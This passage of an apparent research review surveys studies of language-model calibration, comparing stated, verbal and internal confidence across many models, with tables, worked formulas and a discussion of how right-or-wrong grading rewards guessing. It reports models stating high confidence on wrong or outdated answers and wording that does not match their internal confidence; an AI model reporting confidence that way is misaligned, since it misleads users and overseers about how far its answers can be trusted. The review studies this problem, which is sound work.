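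In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). These estimates were better when the model first saw several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

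Most people use models that have been trained further on human ratings of their answers, and some studies had suggested that this training damages the calibration of a model's word-by-word probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used three question sets to compare those probabilities with the stated confidence in the text of answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated, and its expected calibration error was often half as large.

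Hedges were harder to teach than numerical confidence. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes an attempt to train GPT-3 to add a weakening phrase when its internal probability was low and a strengthening phrase when it was high. The model was right 74 percent of the time when it added a weakening phrase and 83 percent of the time when it didn't. Strengthening phrases didn't indicate whether an answer was correct, since accuracy was 79 percent with or without them.

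### Eighty models and three measures of confidence

The broadest comparison covers 80 models released up to spring 2025. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, gave them MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options in subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if it was uncertain. The researchers then took three measures from the same response:

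- **Token probability** is the average probability that the model gave to each word fragment it wrote, over the whole response.
- **Numeric confidence** is the figure that the model stated.
- **Verbal confidence** is a score from 0 to 1 that a second model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, gave after reading the response with the figure removed.

The instructions to the second model included scored example answers about a television episode. An answer that began "I think" got 0.8, an explicit statement of uncertainty got 0.6, an answer that named two possible episodes got 0.5, and "I don't know" got 0. The scores therefore mix hedging with vagueness. Tao and colleagues checked the second model with the kind of test that Belem and colleagues had used, and it put 13 expressions in a sensible order. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the check was small and that the model's reliability as a judge of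 other material is unclear.

Averaged over all 80 models, verbal confidence did best, with calibration error and AUROC about 10 percent better than the next-best measure. The results for individual models are less consistent. The table gives calibration error in percentage points (lower is better) and AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing). A dash means the researchers had no usable token probabilities.

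| Model | Accuracy | Error: token | Error: numeric | Error: verbal | AUROC: token | AUROC: numeric | AUROC: verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 7.4 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 9.1 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – | 11.9 | 11.8 | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 16.4 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
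| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | – | 5.5 | 9.4 | – | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 88.0% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 21.9 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Verbal confidence had no clear advantage over numeric confidence in these stronger models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was both less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In all five OpenAI models for which Tao and colleagues had token probabilities, those probabilities were better calibrated than stated numbers but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration result is the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for earlier models.

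### Why verbal confidence came out ahead

Most of the gain comes from weak models, as Alibaba's Qwen3 family shows. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In any case, average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The table applies this limit to the published figures for the Qwen3 family with reasoning mode off.

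| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | Error: numeric | Highest possible average, numeric | Error: verbal | Highest possible average, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 66.3 | 91% | 35.6 | 60% |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 49.9 | 90% | 33.7 | 74% |
| 4B | 52.9% | 37.0 | 90% | 32.8 | 86% |
| 8B | 58.7% | 32.0 | 91% | 29.9 | 89% |
| 14B | 63.2% | 26.6 | 90% | 24.7 | 88% |
| 32B | 69.7% | 22.8 | 93% | 21.8 | 92% |

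The models' average stated confidence was probably about 90 percent at every size, while their accuracy ranged from 25 to 70 percent. Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models generally give more reliable estimates. In this family, stated numbers became better calibrated mostly because the models gave more right answers, not because they adjusted their confidence. Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out longer working before it answers, had a similar effect on the 32B model, raising accuracy by 14 points and cutting the numeric error by 13.

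Verbal confidence looks better for the smallest models because the judge gave their responses much lower confidence scores, though not always because the models hedged. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. For Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC was 0.76 for verbal confidence and 0.53 for the stated number. Readers can take a sloppy answer as a warning of error, but they won't get that warning from a strong model's fluent report.

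The judge may also have known some of the answers. It saw the question along with the response, and Llama 4 Maverick answers 79 percent of these questions correctly itself. Belem and colleagues had found that models give the same probability word a lower number when they judge the claim to be false. If the judge did this too, its scores partly measured its agreement with the answer, which would raise the AUROC without any contribution from the hedges. Human readers could serve as a check. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected human annotations of 50 model-written answers to a question, ranging from highly confident ones to refusals.

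Token probability is averaged over the whole response, so it can fall when the explanation is unusually worded, whether or not the answer is right. In all six Qwen3 sizes with a published comparison, further training improved the calibration of stated numbers by 3 to 7 points but worsened that of token probabilities by 2 to 10 points. Tao and colleagues write that training improved all three measures, but their own results contradict this for token probabilities.

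### Accuracy without calibration

GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1's stated confidence was off by more than twice as much. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged at most about 97 percent and Grok 3's at most about 86. Models with similar knowledge can evidently state quite different levels of confidence. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, was right on 91.5 percent of the questions, and its stated confidence was off by only 7.5 points, but its AUROC of 0.58 means that its confidence was of little use for finding its errors.

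The example Tao and colleagues stress is less reliable. They write that Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode had excellent calibration but only moderate accuracy, 67 percent. Their full results give its accuracy as 88.0 percent, which would make it one of the most accurate models in the study. The lower figure may count unusable responses as wrong, although the paper doesn't say so. On average, the researchers dropped 17 percent of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score. Reasoning models sometimes ran out of space before answering, and if that happened more often on hard questions, the remaining questions make those models look better than they are.

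AUROC for verbal confidence also varied by subject, and was more than 10 percent higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. Political and military judgments have more in common with the second group.

### Two newer models on 100 trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set. Each model gave a short answer and its confidence together. In a separate query, it estimated P(True), the probability that its answer was correct. It then answered the question three more times, and the share of these answers that matched the original was a third measure of its confidence.

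| Model and measure | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash: stated with the answer | 0.042 | 2.9 points | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek Flash: P(True) | 0.132 | 13.3 points | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek Flash: agreement of samples | 0.057 | 6.4 points | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: stated with the answer | 0.049 | 4.8 points | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: P(True) | 0.061 | 7.5 points | 0.96 |
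| Claude Sonnet 5: agreement of samples | 0.148 | 14.4 points | 0.79 |

The confidence given with each answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Its Brier scores were also much better than those from always stating the model's overall accuracy, which would be 0.083 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.074 for Claude Sonnet 5. P(True) was less consistent between models. In this second query, DeepSeek Flash gave its answers an average probability of 78 percent although 91 percent were right, so it was underconfident there but not in the first query.

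These results are encouraging but rest on very few mistakes. After Meyer and colleagues excluded one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash had nine wrong answers and Claude Sonnet 5 had eight. Since AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, each of DeepSeek Flash's mistakes accounts for a ninth of its score, and one more confident mistake could have lowered the score by about 0.1. The preprint's figures are far higher than the AUROCs of roughly 0.75 in the 80-model study, but its questions were easier and its models newer, so it is hard to tell how much the models have improved.

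Sample agreement was the weakest signal because a model can make the same mistake every time. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The errors included a wrong boxer and a wrong account of the origin of ambulances. Four matching answers from one model therefore provide less confirmation than four independent sources would. Agreement did better on MMLU-Pro, where Tao and colleagues found a calibration error of 8 points for ten samples from Qwen3-32B, against 22 for verbal confidence. That model was wrong on about 30 percent of questions, and having ten options to choose from may make its guesses vary more.

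The confidence numbers also changed when only the prompt changed. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as a probability of being right from 0 to 100 and once as a probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The results differed from P(True) by an average of 4 to 8 points, and 4 to 9 percent of the answers crossed 80 percent, the border between "likely" and "very likely" in Directive 203. Software that converted the numbers to the directive's terms would have given those answers a different term, though the answers and the evidence were the same.

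The answer key caused some marking errors. Automatic marking gave accuracies of 86 and 88 percent, but manual checking raised them to 91 and 92 percent. One entry in the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. When the key is wrong, a correct answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched an error in the key.

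In a test on longer text, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but human reviewers overturned 15 of those verdicts. The five claims still marked as contradicted had an average confidence of 83 percent, which was lower than the 92 percent for supported claims but high enough that a reader would hardly treat them as probably false.

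### Estimates of quantities

Analysts also estimate quantities, as their predecessors did when they attached margins of error to Soviet production figures. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested this skill with 178 statistics that a model was unlikely to have seen. They used databases on US salaries, company finance and Americans' health to compute averages for randomly defined groups, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a given range. The model gave each estimate as a probability distribution, with a centre and a width, so the researchers could compare its uncertainty with its errors.

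The baseline is a second estimate made from five random entries in the relevant group, such as five patients. The table shows how OpenAI's o4-mini did. The score in the last column is in effect the Brier score extended from a single yes-or-no claim to a whole distribution. A value above 1 means the model did worse than the five-entry estimate.

| Subject | Statistics | Model closer than five entries | Model and five entries closer than entries alone | Score relative to five entries |
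|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 43 | 37% | 71% | 2.42 |
| Company finance | 61 | 51% | 70% | 1.01 |
| Health | 74 | 74% | 70% | 1.17 |

The models' estimates were useful as a starting point, since adding them to a few real data points usually helped. Their stated uncertainty was less useful. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For company finance, even the best models needed three standard deviations to cover 80 percent, so their ranges should have been more than twice as wide. The models were also overconfident about health but underconfident about salaries, so widening every range would have helped for finance and health but hurt for salaries.

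Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Wider ranges accompanied larger errors in the health data, but not reliably in the other two datasets. Changing the temperature, the system prompt or the method of asking made no important difference to the overall performance of o4-mini or GPT-4o. This is compatible with the prompt effects that Meyer and colleagues found, because individual estimates can move in either direction without changing average quality. The models are more than a year old, and Renda and colleagues did not let the models search for data, which an analyst's assistant could normally do.

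### Chatbots with no stated probability

Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, examines the answers they are more likely to get. Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. None of these criteria compares stated confidence with accuracy, so the study can't show how well calibrated the chatbots are.

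The study provides a set of errors on questions whose right answers change over time. The chatbots were mostly accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and lists several mistakes. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August.

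Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, says the main problem is that models give correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. This agrees with the Qwen3 models' near-constant stated confidence of 90 percent, but it is an impression from only 22 questions, even though the staff asked them repeatedly. A fixed answer key can't detect outdated answers. A model might be well calibrated on trivia from before its training ended but overconfident about who holds an office today.

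### Whether right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One proposed explanation for confident errors is the way developers and researchers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Most evaluations give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right:

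expected score for guessing = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way and give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, which Tao and colleagues used.

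Kalai and colleagues want the creators of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think a few separate tests for false statements would not outweigh the existing incentive to guess. The simplest change is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a one-point penalty, a guess that is 30 percent likely to be right scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average, and a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. A three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75 percent.

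The Brier score doesn't require choosing a threshold, and lower scores are better. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, a model that states 30 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.21, while one that states 100 percent has an expected score of 0.70. Stating the true probability gives the best expected score. But the Brier score can't replace accuracy, since a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence in each.

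Grading only the answer explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. "Paris, 30 percent sure" and "Paris, 99 percent sure" get the same mark, so a model has a reason to answer but no reason to exaggerate the number. Something else must have pushed the numbers up, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* suggests that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. In the Qwen3 family, however, the stated numbers were better calibrated after the further training, so such training does not always make stated confidence worse.

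Grading can't be the whole cause of false statements either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper keeps that part of the theory, tracing false statements to the statistics of learning from text, where some facts can't be told apart from plausible errors. It uses grading to explain why they persist after later training. The grading explanation also assumes that developers train their models towards benchmark scores. Training the same model under two scoring rules would test that explanation more directly than the arithmetic does.

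A penalty can also lead a model to withhold useful guesses. If a model answers "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 50 percent, it may leave out a 30 percent chance of something grave that an intelligence customer needs to hear about. That reader would be better served by the model's best guess with an honest 30 percent attached. Benchmarks that reward only abstention would not teach a model to do this. Neither would benchmarks that only record how often models abstain, as the Open Data Institute does for 11 models in CitizenQuery-UK, its set of more than 22,000 questions and answers about British public services.

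## Stated confidence compared with signals inside the model

Calibration tests require known correct answers, which aren't available for much of what analysts write. Comparing a model's wording with signals from inside the model doesn't require them. The comparison can show whether a model that writes "almost certainly" would give the same answer if asked again or came close to giving a different one, but not whether the answer is right.

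### Estimating internal confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and then choosing one. Researchers who can see these probabilities can use them to measure the model's confidence in its answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives 62 percent to "A", 28 percent to the other three options together, and 10 percent to text that is not an option. Dividing 62 by the 90 percent that went to valid options gives a confidence of 0.69 in "A". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method for tasks with a fixed list of answers in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*.

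Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "1961" and "August 4, 1961" split the probability of a single answer. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times and check how often the answers conflict. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured a model's confidence as the share of 20 extra answers that did not contradict the original. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to judge which answers conflicted, and on 100 examples the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Liu and Cohan later used the same measure of confidence to study hedges.

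Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but it describes the whole spread instead of rating one answer. Researchers group the answers by meaning and estimate the probability p of each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Semantic entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, 0.50 if they split 80 to 20, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Zhang and colleagues used it for their free-text tasks, but the formula in their paper averages the logarithms without weighting them by each meaning's probability. Read literally, that formula would rate an 80–20 split as more uncertain (0.92) than an even one (0.69), which is a reason for some caution about their free-text results.

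Researchers with full access to a model can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Unlike the other methods, a probe has to be trained on questions with known answers.

None of these signals is the model's "true" confidence. Token probabilities can be badly calibrated, and repeated answers can share the same mistake, as some did in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues.

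### A faithful answer can be wrong

Wording is faithful when its strength matches the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues score this by splitting a response into claims. For each claim, they compare the model's internal confidence with the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone.

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

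Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". A reader would take the first claim as certain, and the model's confidence in it is also 1, so the gap between the two is 0. If "possibly" suggests a confidence of 0.40 to a reader but 19 of 20 extra answers from the model agree on 1961, the gap for the birth year is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The response scores 1 minus the average gap, 1 − 0.55/2, or about 0.73. It loses points because "possibly" conveys more doubt than the extra answers show. A response would also lose points for stating a claim flatly when the extra answers disagree.

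An answer can be faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be wrong. In September 2026, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. If 20 more attempts had all named Starmer, the model's internal confidence would be 1. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so the answer would get a perfect faithfulness score but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Writing "probably Keir Starmer" would have given readers a warning they needed. If they took this as 70 percent, the Brier score would improve to 0.49, but faithfulness would fall to 0.70.

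Stated confidence can also be calibrated without being faithful to the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its internal confidence is 100 percent and it is always right, and on the other 50 its internal confidence is 40 percent and it is right 20 times. If it says "70 percent sure" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, since 70 of the 100 answers are right. But its stated confidence is 30 points off its internal confidence on every question, and a reader can't tell which answers the model was unsure about.

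*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, for a measure of how surprising the correct answer would be to someone who believed the stated confidence. Those scores depend on the answer key, so they can't be compared with the ones here.

### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely stated confidence follows internal confidence in 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the other two required free text. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by 10 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

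Across combinations of task, model and prompt, average stated confidence had a correlation of 0.48 with average internal confidence. Within a single combination, the correlation between stated and internal confidence for individual answers averaged only 0.135. A correlation that low is of little help to a user deciding which individual answers to check.

Zhang and colleagues then compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

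| Measure on tasks with fixed answers | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance from internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 19.1 points | 28.7 points | below 0.001 |

The instruction-tuned models generally stated higher confidence, and their stated confidence was further from their internal confidence and much worse calibrated. Their slightly higher correlation could be due to chance. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the figures for these models are more relevant to ordinary users.

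The low correlations don't prove that models lack access to their own uncertainty. Many instruction-tuned models had token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence close to 10 on nearly every question, which leaves too little variation for a strong correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same score. Models that used a wider range of scores had higher correlations, but their scores were also further from their internal confidence, so a wider range is not a complete remedy.

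Changing the prompt mostly shifted the model's confidence scores without improving them. Criticism, approval and irrelevant text placed before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to internal confidence. Telling the model that its score should reflect its own final probabilities made no significant difference. When every example in the prompt showed the same confidence score, the model's own scores bunched together.

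Even weak signals can help rank answers. In a small side test, Zhang and colleagues collected 16 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by the answer's stated score raised this to 78.3 percent. The main study is limited because it covered no closed models and used at most 200 questions for each of its larger tasks.

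### The score that Yona and colleagues introduced

A model that always sounds certain gets a high average faithfulness score on easy questions because its internal confidence on them is high. Yona and colleagues corrected for this by sorting answers into ten equal bands of internal confidence, averaging faithfulness within each band, and then averaging the bands. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A perfect score is 1, and they give 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording doesn't depend on its internal confidence, whether it always answers decisively or picks a level of decisiveness at random.

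That baseline is too low for some strategies. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model always writes with the same decisiveness c, then

cMFG = 1 − (c² + (1 − c)²) / 2

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this measure, while one that always expresses 50% confidence (c = 0.5) scores 0.75. A model that picks its decisiveness uniformly at random would score about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that the model now hedges every answer.

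Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well each model's wording matched its internal confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped some models. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set, but fell back to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. Even the best score was lower than a model would get by expressing fifty-fifty confidence in every answer. The researchers also found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which is better evidence of the mismatch than the scores are.

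The gap has not closed since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives leading models scores of 0.5 to 0.7. The measure also works much better for short answers with one claim than for long arguments. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that existing methods can't handle the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering, in which confidence may change from step to step.

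### Prompting models to reflect on their confidence

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that would do better. They first improved the judge that scores decisiveness. When they rewrote 300 answers to include hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, their judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for Yona and colleagues' earlier judge. The older scores are therefore a poor measure of how readers interpret the wording, at least for the weaker hedges, where the earlier judge did worst.

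The first version of *MetaFaith* (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, both with no special instruction and with four short prompts that asked them to express uncertainty. The table shows five of the larger or better-known models. The "best prompt" scores overstate the models' performance because the researchers picked the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results. The last column shows how closely average decisiveness followed average internal confidence across datasets and prompts.

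| Model | cMFG, no instruction | cMFG, best prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The prompts raised the scores, but none of these five correlations is statistically significant. The models seem to have hedged more often without hedging in the right places.

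*MetaFaith* uses a master prompt to have one model write instructions for another. The instructions tell the second model to reflect on how sure it is and to express that uncertainty in its answer. They go into the system prompt, so the method needs neither retraining nor access to the model's weights, and the same instructions work across tasks. In tests on 19 models, they improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent. The models' internal confidence hardly changed, which suggests that the gain came from how they worded their answers.

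The 61 percent figure is the largest gain rather than a typical one, and it depends on a low starting point. A model that rose from 0.41 to 0.66 would improve by 61 percent but still score below one that always said "fifty-fifty". Human judges preferred the *MetaFaith* answers 83 percent of the time. The abstract says they were compared with the original answers, but the introduction says they were compared with answers from a simple prompt that asked for uncertainty, which would be a harder test. With either comparison, it remains unclear whether a prompted model can tell how sure it is of a particular claim or has only learned to sound more careful.

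Liu and colleagues also warn that methods for making confidence match accuracy can damage faithfulness. In tests in the paper's first version, two such methods cut cMFG from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.10 and 0.29. But if a model's answers are spread evenly over all ten confidence bands, the lowest possible score is 0.25, because a gap can't exceed the distance to the farther end of the scale. Many of the reported scores are lower, so some bands must have been empty or unevenly filled, which makes the figures weak evidence of how much harm the methods do.

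### Training models on fixed hedges

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that changes the model itself. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues made the training data in four steps:

1. They sampled an answer from the model.
2. They estimated the model's confidence in it from how many of its other answers to the question did not contradict it.
3. They looked up the hedge assigned to that level of confidence.
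4. They had a second model rewrite the answer to include the hedge.

They repeated this for ten sampled answers to each of 5,654 questions and trained the model on the results. The full method also splits each answer into claims, but the researchers skipped this step because at least 98 percent of the short answers made only one claim. The method needs no answer key because it teaches the model how to describe its confidence and isn't meant to correct its knowledge. The hedges are based on human averages from Vogel and colleagues, and several differ from the terms on the US official scale.

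| Internal confidence | Hedge used in training | Term in US Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | "certain" | "very likely" or "almost certain" |
| 80–90% | "very likely" | "very likely" |
| 70–80% | "quite likely" | "likely" |
| 55–70% | "likely" | "likely" |
| 40–55% | "possible" | "unlikely" or "roughly even chance" |
| 30–40% | "somewhat doubtful" | "unlikely" |
| 20–30% | "unlikely" | "unlikely" |
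| 10–20% | "almost impossible" | "very unlikely" |
| 0–10% | "impossible" | "remote" or "very unlikely" |

Training raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on the dataset that supplied the training questions, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other datasets. Prompting the model to hedge raised it to only 0.58 to 0.60. The share of responses that contained the correct answer fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Two smaller models reached 0.71 and 0.79.

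These scores are close to the 0.75 that always answering "fifty-fifty" would score, but the trained model varied its hedges. It used "impossible" for 34 percent of its answers, "almost impossible" for 20 percent, and the other phrases for the rest. Randomly shuffling these hedges among its answers would score about 0.63 by the formula above, so 0.78 is evidence that the model matched hedges to its confidence. A version that gave numbers instead of words scored 0.81, but its numbers never exceeded 80 percent, and shuffling them would score about 0.70.

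The trained model's hedges often match its confidence but read awkwardly. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This accurately reports low confidence, but it gives the reader a name and a reason to reject it. An intelligence agency would have a worse problem at the ends of the scale, because a model with 9 percent confidence in a report of an attack would call the attack "impossible". Developers could replace the phrases with official terms, since a second set of hedges worked just as well, with a score of 0.80. However, the researchers also gave the new set's meanings to the model that judged decisiveness. The result shows that a model can learn any sensible list, but it doesn't show that readers would interpret the new words as intended.

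Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be "confidently wrong", and they tested only short factual answers. The method may also be less reliable than their results suggest. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a preregistered attempt that failed to train a small Google model to state confidence that matched the agreement among its answers. The method worked only with changes the researchers made after seeing the failure.

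### Which internal signal to match

Aligning words with internal confidence is worthwhile only if internal confidence is informative, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals and found calibration errors of 3.6 points for stated confidence, 3.7 for an internal signal and 4.3 for agreement among repeated answers, differences that could be due to chance. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates true claims from false ones. These averages cover different questions for each signal, so the comparison is imperfect.

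Stated confidence did better in other tests. Meyer and colleagues found that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than repeated answers did on trivia questions. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on 200 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 0.76 for agreement among five answers. If GPT-5 learned to match its wording to the agreement among its answers, the wording might reflect that signal more faithfully but be less useful for judging which answers are right.

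Probes are sometimes better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. The probe and the stated forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but the calibration error was 4.4 points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated forecasts. When the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time. Because the two discriminate equally well, a simple correction table built from past forecasts might remove much of the difference in calibration without access to the model's activations.

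*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used such an internal estimate to adjust the model's activations as the model stated its confidence, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This supports the view that models often hold information about their accuracy that isn't reflected in their stated confidence. The method is for developers, since customers of a closed model can't edit its activations.

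*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) estimates a model's confidence by adding up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. If a model gives 45 percent to "urgent review" and 15 percent to "immediate escalation", the probability of an urgent case is 60 percent, and it stays at 60 if a reworded prompt changes the split to 20 and 40. Dixon then fits a correction on cases where the right probabilities are known. On 200 short market commentaries, labels chosen from the phrase probabilities matched the reference labels 88.5 percent of the time, against 81.5 percent for labels chosen from the probabilities the model printed. The reference labels came from a manual check of what each text supported, so the result doesn't measure how well the method forecasts markets.

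The simulated cases in the same study, for which Dixon knew the exact probabilities, matter more for deciding what a model's stated confidence should match. The spread of the uncorrected phrase probabilities had no correlation with the real uncertainty, and the correlation rose to 0.74 only after correction. A model whose words matched its uncorrected probabilities could therefore express confidence that had little relation to the real uncertainty.

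The correction also did not stop the prompt's presentation from affecting the result. When the prompt was reworded, the result stayed within a preset margin in 94 to 100 percent of cases, but when the evidence came before the definitions, it did so in only 71 to 81 percent. The study tested two small OpenAI models, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, an agency using this method would need to keep the material in its prompts in the same order.

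### Giving a range instead of one number

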